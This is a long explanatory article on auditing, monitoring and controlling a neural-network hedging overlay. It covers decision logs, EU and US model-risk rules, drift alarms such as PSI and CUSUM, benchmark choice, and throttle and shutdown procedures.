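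The opposing view is that the policy itself must be readable. Cynthia Rudin, whose 2019 article Zhang cites, argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Zernikov's short formulas are an example in hedging. A reviewer can check them before the first trade, whereas a log covers only situations that have already happened. Lucius and colleagues call their network compact and simple to audit, but if it takes the 240 inputs as one list, it has about 128,000 weights.

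After a loss, a full log that can be replayed is usually enough to tell whether the inputs or the limits were at fault, and a readable policy adds little. Before launch there is no log, so the firm has to choose between reading the policy and testing it on many simulated days. Testing may be enough for an overlay confined to a band from −0.6 to 0. A readable policy is more useful where the limits are loose or the firm can't simulate the markets it worries about.

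An experiment could measure the difference by planting faults in the data, limits and policy of a simulated overlay. One group of risk managers would get the full log and replay tools, a second would also get a formula that replaces the network, and a third would get only the orders. Researchers would count how many faults each group traced correctly and how many policy faults it found before the first trade. Zhang reports no such trial, so the claim that the records help auditors rests on the records' design.

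### What the rules require in 2026

EU rules are stricter about changes to trading software than about individual decisions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to record each material change to the software, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. A person chosen by senior management must review each change beforehand. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for every order. These provisions don't require the firm to keep a network's inputs or proposals.

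The regulation's last chapter, *High-Frequency Algorithmic Trading Technique and Final Provisions*, requires firms that use high-frequency techniques to record the details of each order immediately and keep them for five years. A daily overlay is not a high-frequency technique. Other investment firms have a separate, general duty to keep records of orders.

The fund in the running example may not be an investment firm. If its program generates the orders and an investment firm executes them, ESMA holds the executing firm responsible for complying with the regulation. That firm would have good reason to ask the fund for its logs.

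In its 2026 briefing, ESMA also concludes that a firm's algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. It bases this on the regulation's requirement that compliance staff have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. ESMA sets no test for a good explanation and doesn't ask for one per trade. A firm could reasonably answer with a description of the inputs, a set of replayed examples and a list of the limits, but a supervisor could ask for more. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because, as ESMA notes, AI-based trading is outside the Act's high-risk category, which the EU reviews every year.

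ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retrains its policy ten times and, on the same inputs, each new version's proposed hedge is 0.03 larger than the last. Each change would pass a tolerance of 0.05, but the total is 0.30, half of the fund's permitted band. To catch this, the firm can replay the inputs stored in its decision log through each new version and compare the proposed hedges with those of the last version it fully tested.

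Much of the literature cites US guidance that no longer applies. SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter on managing model risk, was the basis for bank practice for 15 years, and Zhang designed Tail-Safe's audit procedures partly around it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the three federal bank regulators replaced the letter and several related documents on 17 April 2026.

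The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act against unsafe practices. Its passage on documentation is two sentences long and doesn't mention logs of individual decisions. The regulators also accept that, for some models, measures of interpretability or comparison with other models may be more practical than a review of the underlying theory.

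The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models. A small hedging network probably falls within it, though a bank might argue that a policy that trades without approval counts as an agent. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical or financial theory behind it, and a position clip fits that description. A bank that documented only what the guidance calls a model could therefore document the network thoroughly but have no record of the limits that determined most of its trades.

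### Unauthorised changes, tampering and retention

Two Sigma, a hedge fund firm that manages more than $60 billion, shows how costly poor control over model changes can be. In January 2025, the SEC said that employees had identified weaknesses in some of the firm's investment models by March 2019, but the firm didn't address them until August 2023 (Newsfile, *SEC Charges Two Sigma for Failing to Address Known Vulnerabilities*). The SEC also said that Two Sigma had failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. The firm repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations (Bloomberg Law, *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges*, 2025).

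The SEC's complaint was about weak procedures and supervision, so the case doesn't prove that better logs would have prevented the losses. A log helps only if someone acts on it, and staff knew about the weaknesses for more than four years.

A log can make an unauthorised change to the policy's weights or settings hard to miss. Before each decision, the program computes hashes of the weights and settings it has loaded and compares them with a list of approved versions. If they don't match, it refuses to trade and alerts the risk department. The program must compute the hashes itself, because a version name typed in by a developer stays the same when someone edits the file. Developers must not be able to edit the approved list.

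The log also needs protection. Zhang recommends records with permanent identifiers, timestamps and hashes, and read-only access for internal auditors. Often, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes the proposal from −0.75 to −0.60, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the next entry. A person who can rewrite the whole log could recompute every hash, so the firm should send the latest one to an outside party, such as its custodian, each day. Hashes protect entries only after the program has written them, so someone also has to compare the log with the broker's statements to find trades with no entry.

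Five years is a sensible minimum for keeping these records, but it may be too short. On a 25-day schedule, five years gives only about 50 decisions, a small sample for judging a policy. Problems can also take more than five years to emerge. Under a five-year rule, a firm in Two Sigma's position could have deleted its entries from March 2019 before the SEC announced its case, unless the investigation already required it to keep them. The firm should keep the weights, code and settings for as long as the entries that refer to them, because without W-14 nobody can replay the decision to propose −0.75.

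## When a departure from the benchmark hedge is a fault

A decision log records daily how the policy's hedge differed from the benchmark. Deciding whether a difference is a fault is harder, because a working policy can improve on the benchmark only by departing from it, and a policy that has broken down will usually depart from it too.

### Measuring the gap

Let hₜ be the size of the policy's hedge on day t and bₜ the size of the benchmark hedge, so that an overlay of −0.40 is a hedge of 0.40. The gap is hₜ − bₜ. When it is negative, the policy hedges less than the benchmark, or underhedges. Suppose the fund's benchmark is a constant 0.30, its hedge starts there, and over the next five days it is 0.30, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.30. The usual measures are then:

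- Mean gap: (1/n) Σ(hₜ − bₜ) = 0
- Mean absolute gap: (1/n) Σ|hₜ − bₜ| = 0.04
- Share of days underhedged: days with hₜ < bₜ, divided by n = 20%
- Turnover: Σ|hₜ − hₜ₋₁| = 0.40, or $40 million
- Cost per unit traded: total cost divided by turnover = $72,000 / $40 million = 18 basis points

The gap between the policy's hedge and the benchmark can average zero over a week of pointless trading, but the trading will show up in the mean absolute gap and the turnover. The share of days underhedged counts a shortfall of 0.001 the same as one of 0.2. Cost per unit traded helps explain why total trading costs have risen. If it doubles while turnover stays the same, the market or the execution has got worse. Total costs can also double at the same unit cost because the policy is trading twice as much.

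The firm should measure the gap from the benchmark for proposed hedges as well as executed ones. On the day recorded in the decision log, the policy proposed a hedge 0.45 larger than the benchmark, but the limits and the partial fill left the executed hedge only 0.08 larger. The fund's band keeps the executed hedge within 0.30 of this benchmark whatever the network proposes, so the executed gap can look acceptable even when the proposed gap is too large.

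Turnover also depends on the trading schedule. With positions between −2 and 2 and one trade every 25 days, average turnover can't exceed 0.16 units of exposure a day, even if the policy moves from one extreme to the other at every trade. Lucius and colleagues report average turnover below one unit a day and take this as a sign that training discouraged excessive trading, but the position limits and schedule alone would keep it below one.

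### Tests for a shift in inputs or actions

The population stability index (PSI), which banks use to monitor credit-scoring models, compares how a variable's values spread over a set of bins now and in a reference period:

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of values in bin j in the reference period and Pⱼ is the share now. Suppose 50% of the fund's hedges used to be below 0.2, 30% between 0.2 and 0.4, and 20% above 0.4, and the shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%. The PSI is 0.24. By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and 0.25 or more means a substantial one, so this counts as a small change, although large hedges have become twice as common.

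The rule ignores the sample size and the number of bins, as Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). With ten bins and 63 independent readings, about three months of daily market data, the PSI exceeds 0.1 roughly 70% of the time even if nothing has changed. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (2026), Singh monitored 30 simulated days of census data with no drift. A PSI threshold of 0.2 gave an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 with batches of 100, and on fewer than two with batches of 200. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest difference between two cumulative distributions, gave almost no false alarms at any batch size. The figures for the rival tests deserve some caution, however, because Singh says a stricter threshold substantially reduced false alarms, but the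 detailed tables show the same counts with and without it.

Small samples are a bigger problem with market data, because each day resembles the one before. The VIX may stay in three of ten bins for a whole quarter, and a single empty bin makes the PSI infinite. Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend a simpler measure, the overlap Σ min(Pⱼ, qⱼ), which stays finite and is easy to explain to a committee. The overlap in the example is 80%. They also describe how to find a threshold by simulating samples from the reference period. For a hedging policy, the firm should draw whole quarters from that period rather than separate days, so the simulated samples are as repetitive as real ones.

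The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is better at finding small changes that last. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, give the standard formula:

Uₜ = max(0, Uₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − K)

Here xₜ is today's reading, μ₀ is its normal average and K is half the smallest shift that the fund wants to detect quickly. U starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit H. To watch for underhedging, the fund can use bₜ − hₜ as the reading. Suppose this has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the fund sets K at 0.05 and H at 0.50. If the hedge shrinks by 0.10 and stays at that lower level, U rises by 0.05 a day on average and passes the limit after about ten days.

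The choice of H trades speed against false alarms. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) uses a standard approximation for the average number of readings before an alarm:

(exp(−2θh) + 2θh − 1) / (2θ²)

where θ is the average change in the sum per reading, before the floor at zero applies, and h is the alarm limit plus 1.166, both in standard deviations. For the fund, θ is −0.5 in normal times and +0.5 after the shift. With H at 0.50, false alarms come about every 938 readings and detection takes 10. With H at 0.40, the figures are 338 and 8. A policy that produces one reading every 25 trading days would need about a year to reveal the shift. The firm can shorten this by running the network every day without trading on the result, though consecutive proposals share 29 of their 30 days of inputs and so add less information than their number suggests.

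The approximation assumes independent readings that follow a bell curve. The wireless study missed its false-alarm targets when readings had heavy tails and the calibration period was short. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, reports that a CUSUM monitor caught 40 of 48 artificial shifts and raised 27 false alarms. In a smaller test, the highest limit removed every false alarm but increased the average delay from 1.25 to 5.25 monitoring windows.

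Franck and colleagues also note that quality engineers fix μ₀ in advance, while much machine-learning monitoring uses a running average of all readings so far. A fixed value is safer for a hedging policy, because a running average follows a slow drift and makes it look normal.

### Four reasons for a wider gap

A network with fixed weights and no randomness always gives the same output for the same inputs. So if the firm hasn't changed the policy, a wider gap between the policy's hedge and the benchmark hedge must come from the inputs or from the benchmark.

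The least worrying explanation for a growing gap from the benchmark hedge is that the market has changed. Suppose a policy underhedges by 0.02 on calm days and 0.08 on volatile ones. If volatile days rise from 20% to 60% of the total, the mean gap grows from −0.032 to −0.056, even though the policy treats each kind of day as before. The firm can check this by comparing earlier and recent gaps on days with similar volatility. If the gap within each group is unchanged, the policy's behaviour hasn't changed, though it may still be wrong for the new market.

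Faulty inputs can produce the same statistics. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that checks everyone's credit record for marketing. Each customer then has one more enquiry on file and gets a riskier score, although nobody's risk has changed. Similarly, if a data vendor changed its method and raised its implied volatilities by two points, the fund's policy would respond as if volatility had really risen. No stability index can distinguish the two cases, so the firm needs a second data source.

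Retraining is the easiest cause to isolate, since the firm can run the old and new versions on the same logged inputs. Some difference is normal because training starts from random weights. Training several copies on the same data shows how much versions differ by chance, and a new version that differs from the old one by much more than that needs an explanation.

Finally, the benchmark may have become a poor hedge. The firm can't detect this from the gap, so it should also track the benchmark's own hedging errors. In the option data that Zernikov used, the Black-Scholes hedge left 8.3% of the combined variance of the option and the hedge in 2015, but only 0.45% in 2023. A departure from the benchmark could have helped far more in 2015.

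### Nine years of a learned underhedge

Zernikov's study is the best available test of these measures because it reports the gap and the hedging results for the same years. The hedger owns a call option on the S&P 500 and shorts the index against it, so underhedging means shorting too little. For each test year from 2015 to 2023, Zernikov trained a policy on data that ended two years earlier and used the year in between to select which version to test. The 2020 policy, for instance, learned from data through 2018. Each test year has between 75 and 759 episodes, and each episode follows one option for 21 trading days. Trading is free and takes place at the midpoint between the bid and ask prices.

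The network receives the ratio F/K, the time to expiry, the implied volatility and its current position. It doesn't receive the Black-Scholes delta, so any resemblance to a delta hedge comes from training. The training score subtracts points for each day's loss and gives no credit for gains. A hedge that loses $1 on Monday and makes $1 on Tuesday breaks even but still loses points for Monday.

The table compares the policy with a Black-Scholes hedge updated daily. Variance means the variance of the profit or loss at the end of an episode, and downside variance counts only bad outcomes. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

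| Year | Mean gap | Share underhedged | Training score | Downside variance | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | −0.036 | 86.2% | +1.95* | −55%* | −16% |
| 2016 | −0.035 | 95.8% | +1.30* | −35%* | −3% |
| 2017 | −0.009 | 57.1% | +0.41* | −15%* | +21% |
| 2018 | −0.026 | 75.4% | +0.52 | −37% | +1% |
| 2019 | −0.027 | 75.7% | +1.21* | −43%* | −17% |
| 2020 | −0.052 | 82.1% | −0.50 | −49%* | −1% |
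| 2021 | −0.033 | 88.1% | +1.67* | −36%* | +15% |
| 2022 | −0.045 | 93.0% | −1.91* | −6% | −11% |
| 2023 | −0.019 | 67.3% | +0.10 | −15%* | +69%* |

The policy underhedged on average in every year, and most of all when implied volatility was high or the strike was well above the index. The main reason is that implied volatility tends to rise when the index falls. Suppose the index falls by 10 points and a call has a delta of 0.50. With volatility unchanged, the call loses about $5. If implied volatility rises by half a point and each point adds $2 to the call's price, the loss is only $4, and a hedge of 0.40 covers it. The general formula for the hedge with the least variance is

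hedge = delta + vega × Cov(dσ, dS) / Var(dS)

where vega is the change in the option's price per point of implied volatility, and dσ and dS are the changes in implied volatility and the index. The covariance is usually negative, so the best hedge is usually smaller than delta.

This cushion largely disappeared in 2022, when the index fell by 19.9%. Rises in implied volatility offset only 7.9% of the calls' losses from falling prices, the lowest share up to that point. The index and the call fell together in 54.7% of all daily intervals. In those intervals, the policy's short position recovered 92% of the call's average loss, while the Black-Scholes hedge recovered 101%. The policy lost 5.47 points per episode relative to Black-Scholes in those intervals and regained only 3.56 in the rest. Because the score penalizes each day's loss separately, it fell sharply even though the variance of the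 final results hardly changed.

The policy failed in a different way in 2023. Implied volatility was almost unrelated to the index that year, with a correlation of −0.08, so the ordinary delta hedge worked extremely well. The policy kept underhedging, which left it with some exposure to a rising index and raised its variance by 69%. Much of the extra variance came from unexpectedly large gains, though, and its downside variance fell. The increase was also from a very low base, and the policy's 2023 variance of about 0.083 was still below the 0.117 that the Black-Scholes hedge left in 2022.

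Both failures recurred when Zernikov retrained the policies from two other random starting points. The training score for 2022 was −1.9, −3.2 and −2.0 in the three runs, which suggests that the market caused the failure and that chance in training affected its size.

Zernikov also tested each policy, unchanged, on every later year up to 2023, which gives 45 combinations of policy and year. Downside variance was lower than the benchmark's in 36 of them and never significantly higher. Ordinary variance was significantly higher in 17. An old policy may therefore keep reducing bad outcomes while its results become more erratic, and a firm's view of whether the policy is out of date would depend on which variance it monitors.

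### What the short formulas can and can't explain

Zernikov's distilled formulas make the gap easier to check because they give the size it should be in given conditions. The search for them also used a smoothed version of each network's output. Zernikov chose the simplest of the formulas whose error in the validation year was within 10% of the lowest.

The formula for 2016 is

correction = σ(e^(F/K) − 2.949)

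where σ is implied volatility. When F equals K and σ is 20%, the correction is −0.046, and when σ is 40% it doubles to −0.092. A risk manager can therefore see in advance that the gap will widen in a volatile market. The formula for 2017, F/K − 1.045, doesn't include volatility at all. A committee that approved one year's formula would have to start again with the next.

The formulas beat Black-Scholes on expected shortfall by a significant margin in six of the nine years, compared with one year for the networks. Smoothing the network's output alone raised the networks' count from one to four, so some of the detail they had learned was probably noise. But the formulas failed in 2022 and 2023, as the networks did. In 2022 the formula scored even lower than the network, and splitting it into three formulas for different values of F/K did not fix the problem.

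The formulas describe the network less exactly than they appear to. Their hedges differ from the network's by 0.021 on average, while the network's mean gap from Black-Scholes is only about 0.03. In 2017 the average difference was 0.036, four times the network's mean gap from Black-Scholes that year. A firm could still use a formula as a second benchmark and investigate when the network departs from it, because a formula already allows for the expected effect of volatility. But in some years 5% of the differences exceeded 0.07 even though nothing was wrong, so the firm should set the threshold for any alarm on a single day's hedge above 0.07.

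### Testing alarms on the nine years

The yearly results provide a rough test of simple alarms that would have prompted a firm to investigate whenever the yearly mean gap or the share underhedged passed a fixed threshold.

| Alarm | Years in which it goes off |
|---|---|
| Mean gap larger than 0.04 | 2020, 2022 |
| Mean gap larger than 0.03 | 2015, 2016, 2020, 2021, 2022 |
| Mean gap larger than 0.018 | Every year except 2017 |
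| Underhedged more than 90% of the time | 2016, 2022 |

A threshold of 0.04 on the gap catches the failure of 2022 but also sets off the alarm in 2020, when the policy halved downside variance. It misses 2023, when the gap was only 0.019, and a threshold low enough to catch 2023 sets off the alarm in nearly every year. The share underhedged is no better as a signal, since it was highest in 2016, one of the policy's good years.

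Whether 2020 was a false alarm depends on what the firm wants from the hedge. That year, the policy's training score was slightly lower than the benchmark's in all three training runs, but never significantly. A firm that cares only about losses might not count 2023 as a failure, since average profit rose and downside variance fell. A firm has to choose its measure of failure before it can judge an alarm, and the natural choice is the measure it trained the policy to improve.

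The size of the gap between the policy's hedge and the benchmark hedge is a poor alarm because the same gap can help in one market and hurt in another. The correlation between the index and implied volatility is a better candidate because the case for underhedging depends on it and it can be measured quickly. If the correlation is normally −0.7, an estimate from 63 trading days has a standard error of about 0.06, so a weakening to −0.1 would be obvious within a quarter.

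But it is not clear that this alarm would have worked. Zernikov examined these measures because the policy had failed, and a different one stands out in each bad year: the small cushion from implied volatility in 2022 and the near-zero correlation in 2023. With only nine years of data, a measure can easily fit by chance. A measure unrelated to hedging has a 1 in 36 chance of ranking the two bad years highest. If an analyst tries ten such measures and counts a fit whenever the bad years have either the two highest or the two lowest values, the chance of finding at least one fit is about 44%.

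The closest thing to a fair test is another hedge Zernikov built, which corrects delta with a formula based on work by John Hull and Alan White. Zernikov estimated the correction from the year before each test year, so the hedge used the link between the index and implied volatility directly, but with a lag. It had a significantly lower training score than Black-Scholes in 2022 and a 31% higher variance in 2023, so it failed in the same two years as the network. An alarm based on the previous year's link could also have come too late. A 63-day measure might have reacted in time, but Zernikov didn't test one.

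When a conventional correction fails alongside the network, the market is a more likely cause than a fault in the network. A firm could run a hedge with such a correction on paper and look first at the network only when the two hedges diverge.

Researchers could now test the volatility alarm fairly by fixing the measure, the window and the threshold using data up to 2023, then applying them to the nearly three years of market data since. They could also try the same rule on options on other share indices, where a few more failures would make an accidental fit much less likely.

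### Why performance alarms are slow

Lucius and colleagues put the rolling Sharpe ratio first on their list of things to monitor. Over a short window, it is mostly noise. If daily returns are independent, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is approximately

1 / √(number of years)

For a 63-day window, a quarter of a year, the standard error is 2. A sound policy with a true ratio of 0.5 will therefore have a negative measured ratio about 40% of the time, because 0.5 is only a quarter of a standard error above zero. A bad policy with a true ratio of −0.5 will have a positive measured ratio equally often.

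The firm needs about 15 years of data to tell a ratio of 0.5 from zero at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.5 × √years must reach 1.96. Even then, half of all policies with a true ratio of 0.5 would fail the test by chance. For 80% of them to pass, the firm would need 31 years. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (2019) gives similar thresholds for monthly returns. At 94% confidence, a strategy needs a ratio of 2.10 after one year and 0.60 after ten.

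A firm may want evidence that the ratio is above some minimum, which takes longer still. *Is it a great Autonomous FX Trading Strategy* (2021) describes the minimum track record, the number of observations needed to show that a strategy's true ratio exceeds a chosen level. This number grows with the inverse square of the gap between the measured ratio and that level. If the measured ratio is 0.5, showing that the true ratio exceeds 0.25 takes about four times as long as showing that it exceeds zero.

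The Sharpe ratio also has a more basic problem for a hedge, because it depends on which way the market moves. A constant overlay of −0.30 makes money when the index falls and loses it when the index rises, so before costs and interest its Sharpe ratio is the index's ratio with the sign reversed. A sound hedge will therefore have a negative ratio over a good decade for shares, and a falling ratio may only mean that the market has gone up.

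Variance is much quicker to estimate than average return. If the daily errors of two option hedges are independent and follow a bell curve, a true difference in variance of 69%, as in 2023, is about two standard errors after 63 days. Fat tails would make this less precise, but comparing the hedges on the same days improves precision because their errors tend to move together. An option desk should therefore base its early alarms on the size of hedging errors, costs and gaps, and leave the Sharpe ratio for reviews that cover many years.

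### When the gap is a bet

Part of the gap between the learned position and the benchmark hedge may be a market bet unrelated to the risk being hedged. In a 2021 paper, Buehler and colleagues showed that, with no trading costs and a common type of training score, the best learned position is the sum of a hedge for the option and a profit-seeking position that would be the same if there were no option. A firm could estimate the profit-seeking part by training another policy with nothing to hedge and looking at the positions it takes.

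François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, tested for such bets in a simulated market fitted to the S&P 500. They subtracted the delta hedge from the learned hedge and treated the difference as a trading strategy. When they trained the policy to reduce its average loss in the worst 5% of cases, its positions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with delta, and the difference lost a little money on average, as one would expect of a correction that pays for protection. When they used the worst 50% of cases, the policy mostly stopped hedging. The correlation was −0.27, and the difference made an average profit of 1.37 on an option priced at 3.16, with a risk of extreme losses.

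Any firm can run this test on its own log by calculating the profit from just the gap between the policy's hedge and the benchmark hedge. Zernikov's results need the same test. The policies had a higher average profit than Black-Scholes in eight of nine years, but the index mostly rose over the period, and underhedging a long call leaves some exposure to a rising index. Some of the extra profit may therefore be the ordinary reward for owning shares. That reward doesn't explain the whole benefit, because downside variance fell too.

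### Choosing a benchmark

A weak benchmark makes almost any policy look good. In *Distributional Deep Hedging*, Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026) trained hedges for a 30-day call in simulated markets with trading costs of 1%. Every learned hedge beat the delta hedge, but they call this "a weak test" for policies trained on the worst half of outcomes, because the delta hedge did worse than not hedging by that measure. The table gives the scores in their simplest market as percentages of the share price, excluding the money received for the option. The reference is a near-optimal hedge they calculated by working backwards from expiry.

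| Hedge | Average of worst 50% | Average of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | −4.20 | −5.11 |
| Learned hedge | −4.20 | −5.17 |
| No hedge | −4.59 | −10.45 |
| Delta hedge | −4.96 | −5.98 |

For the worst 10% of outcomes, the delta hedge is a reasonable benchmark, but leaving the position unhedged is a terrible one. A benchmark's quality also depends on the trading schedule. When Cherrat and colleagues increased the number of trading dates from ten to thirty, the learned hedge's score for the worst half of outcomes improved by only 0.02, but its lead over the delta hedge rose from 0.76 to 1.56. The delta hedge did worse because it traded on every date regardless of cost. A firm that monitored only the lead would have greatly overestimated how much its policy had improved.

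These trading costs are more than five times the 18 basis points in the fund's example, so delta would do better where trading is cheaper. A near-optimal reference is also practical only for small problems whose market model is known. For most desks, the realistic improvement is to give the benchmark the same advantages as the policy. In their 2025 study of hedging with options, François and colleagues gave each conventional hedge its own no-trade band, tuned to the trading costs and the risk measure. With option trading costs of 2%, the band cut the squared error of the conventional hedge that uses both shares and options from 1.957 to 1.197. A band cut the learned hedge's error only from 0.193 to 0.179. The bands therefore reduced the learned hedge's advantage from tenfold to less than sevenfold.

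The fund has no option, so it has no delta to use as a benchmark. A constant 0.30 is easy to understand, but the gap from it will widen whenever the policy responds to volatility, as it is meant to. Lucius and colleagues' comparisons included a simple rule that increases the hedge when the VIX is high and reduces it when the VIX is low. If such a rule had held a hedge of 0.55 on the day the policy proposed 0.75, the gap would be 0.20 instead of 0.45, and it would measure how far the policy went beyond an ordinary response to a volatile market.

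The fund needs different benchmarks for different purposes. To detect a change in the policy's behaviour, it should compare the policy with the last fully tested version on the same inputs. To judge whether the policy is worth its cost, it should compare it with the VIX rule, a constant hedge at the policy's long-run average, and no overlay at all. The constant hedge separates the value of the policy's timing from the effect of hedging more or less on average. The fund should choose these benchmarks and their settings before launch, because after a bad year anyone can find a benchmark that makes the policy look sound.

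## When to throttle or disable the policy, and who decides

A firm should decide in advance what happens to the hedge when an alarm goes off. An ordinary trading program with no open positions can stop, and the firm loses only its future trades. But stopping a hedging policy leaves the firm with either a hedge that nobody is adjusting or a holding with no hedge, so stopping is not always the safe choice.

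### Throttles and stops

Suppose the overlay stands at −0.50, which leaves the fund with $50 million of exposure, and the risk department has lost confidence in the policy. The department has five main options.

| Response | Effect on the existing position | Before returning to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller size: raise the floor from −0.60 to −0.30 | The fund buys back $20 million of futures, and its exposure rises to $70 million | Find the cause, then lower the floor in steps |
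| Slower trading: halve the daily limit to 0.05 | None | Complete a set number of days without a fault |
| Higher risk aversion, if the policy accepts it as an input | The policy may add to the hedge, up to −0.60 | Lower the input again, though the larger hedge may remain |
| Handover to a fallback fixed at −0.35 | The fund buys back $15 million over two days | Run the policy without trading and check its proposals |
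| Full stop | The program cancels open orders and the overlay stays at −0.50 | The same checks, plus approval from outside the trading desk |

If the policy misbehaves, limiting how far it may move from the fallback is safer than cutting the size of the position, which here increases the fund's risk. With a margin of 0.10 around −0.35, the policy could choose any position from −0.45 to −0.25. The fund would have to buy back only $5 million to get inside that band, and the limit would block a faulty proposal of −0.60 or 0.

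Slower trading limits the cost of a policy that trades back and forth, but it delays a hedge the fund needs. At 0.05 a day, building the full hedge takes 12 days instead of six. The fund could apply the lower limit only to trades that reduce the hedge.

Index futures expire, usually every quarter, and a fully disabled program won't replace them. The hedge will end on the expiry date unless a trader buys back the old contracts and sells new ones.

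Restarting the policy is risky because, after a month on the fallback, its target position may be far from −0.35, and it would then start with a series of large trades. The firm can run it for 20 days without trading, then let it trade within the narrow band, and only then restore the full limits. If the firm has retrained the policy to fix a fault, it needs to test it as a new policy. The European Commission's 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading requires investment firms to have clear testing methods before they deploy a substantial update.

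### Risk aversion as a dial

Most learned policies have one attitude to risk, fixed in training. Murray, Wood and colleagues (2022), in a later paper also called *Deep Hedging*, trained a single network to hedge at many levels of risk aversion, so that a desk could ask for a safer hedge without retraining. The score for a profit or loss X is

U(X) = −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λX)]

where E is the average over simulated paths and λ is the level of risk aversion. When λ is small, the score is roughly the average profit minus λ/2 times its variance. Suppose a hedge costs $1 on average and cuts the variance from 40 to 10. At λ = 0.005 the lower variance is worth about 8 cents, so the policy should leave the position unhedged. At λ = 0.1 it is worth $1.50, so the policy should hedge.

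The network received λ as an input, with values from 0.0001 to 1. Murray and colleagues changed λ while the policy was hedging a 30-day call option in a simulated market. When they raised it from 0.005 to 0.1 on day 5 and to 1 on day 20, the policy immediately increased its hedge each time. When they cut it from 0.01 to 0.0001 on day 15, the policy kept its existing hedge until the option expired, because removing the hedge would have cost money.

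Raising the risk-aversion input, λ, suits a firm that trusts its policy but wants less risk. It doesn't help when the network is faulty, because λ acts only through that network. Raising λ in a crisis also makes the policy trade immediately, at crisis prices. During training, λ stayed fixed along each path, so the network was never trained on a change partway through. The overlay that Lucius and colleagues built has no such input, and its reward contains no risk aversion to adjust.

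### Zhang's triggers and incident levels

Zhang proposes the most specific rules for restricting a learned hedge. Four triggers act automatically.

| Signal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The filter relaxes a limit | One to three steps in a row | Scale down trades and alert model risk staff; freeze the size if it happens again |
| Use of the rate limit | 95th percentile above 95% over ten minutes | Tighten the rate limit and spread out orders |
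| Share of trades that pass the sign gate | Below 85% within a day | Make the gate stricter and review its signals; if that fails, switch to a baseline that uses the filter without the learned policy |
| Size of each training update | 95th percentile above a set limit for five updates | Restrain and slow the training |

Three incident levels then determine which staff take over.

| Level | Condition | Owners | Response |
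|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | The filter changed a trade without relaxing a limit | Trader and market risk | Log it and keep trading |
| S2 | The filter relaxed a limit, or trades repeatedly hit the rate limit | Model risk and compliance | Partly freeze trading and find the cause within a day |
| S3 | The filter's solver failed or ran out of time | Operations and model risk | Switch to a backup and the baseline, and find the cause within four hours |

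Zhang presents the thresholds as examples for each firm to adjust, and reports no live or simulated test of whether the triggers reduce losses. Still, Zhang names an owner and a deadline for each kind of incident, which improves on a general call for clear criteria.

Some of the responses would make the problem worse. Tightening a rate limit because the policy keeps hitting it makes the policy hit it more often. If the fund halved its daily limit each time the policy hit it, an overlay starting at −0.30 would move by 0.10, then 0.05, then 0.025, and would never get past −0.50 however long the crash lasted. Tightening a sign gate that already blocks too much would let even fewer trades through. The fix in Zhang's debugging notes is to loosen the gate.

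The S3 response has a different flaw. The baseline still relies on the filter, which relies on the solver that has just failed. Unless the backup solver works, the firm has no fallback. A fixed position or a hand-calculated hedge would avoid this because neither needs the solver.

The thresholds also assume a system that trades many times a day. Zhang alerts operations staff when the solver fails on more than 0.1% of steps, but a fund that trades daily would reach 0.1% with one failure in four years. All four triggers monitor the filter or the training, not the hedge's results or the quality of its inputs. Zhang sets deadlines for finding the cause of an incident, but the incident levels include no conditions for lifting a freeze.

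### What EU rules require of each order

EU law applies its automatic controls to orders, so they work the same way whether a neural network or a simple formula generates the order. Under the European Commission's regulation, investment firms must check every order before it reaches an exchange. A price collar blocks orders outside a set price range. Other limits cap the value of an order, the number of shares or contracts in it, and the number of messages a program sends to place, change or cancel orders. Firms must also have a repeated-execution throttle, which disables the trading system after a strategy has run a set number of times. The system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

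The regulation's "kill functionality" is the ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately, but it does not close positions. If the fund's broker used it when $6 million of a $10 million sale had gone through, the fund would keep the $6 million of extra hedge. Firms therefore need separate plans for managing positions after a shutdown. They must be able to shut down without disrupting the market and must test these arrangements every year.

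In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA calls hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends adding soft blocks. A soft block warns the trader when an order approaches a limit, and ESMA recommends that overriding it take some effort, such as entering the order again. The fund has little use for a warning just below its $10 million daily limit, because the policy will reach that limit legitimately whenever it calls for a much larger hedge. An order above $10 million means that the clip has failed, so the order check should reject it.

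Checking orders one at a time isn't enough. Suppose an execution program divides a $10 million sale into 20 slices of $500,000 and then gets stuck in a loop. Every slice passes a $10 million cap while the total keeps growing. ESMA expects firms to apply limits to the original order, to each slice and to the running total.

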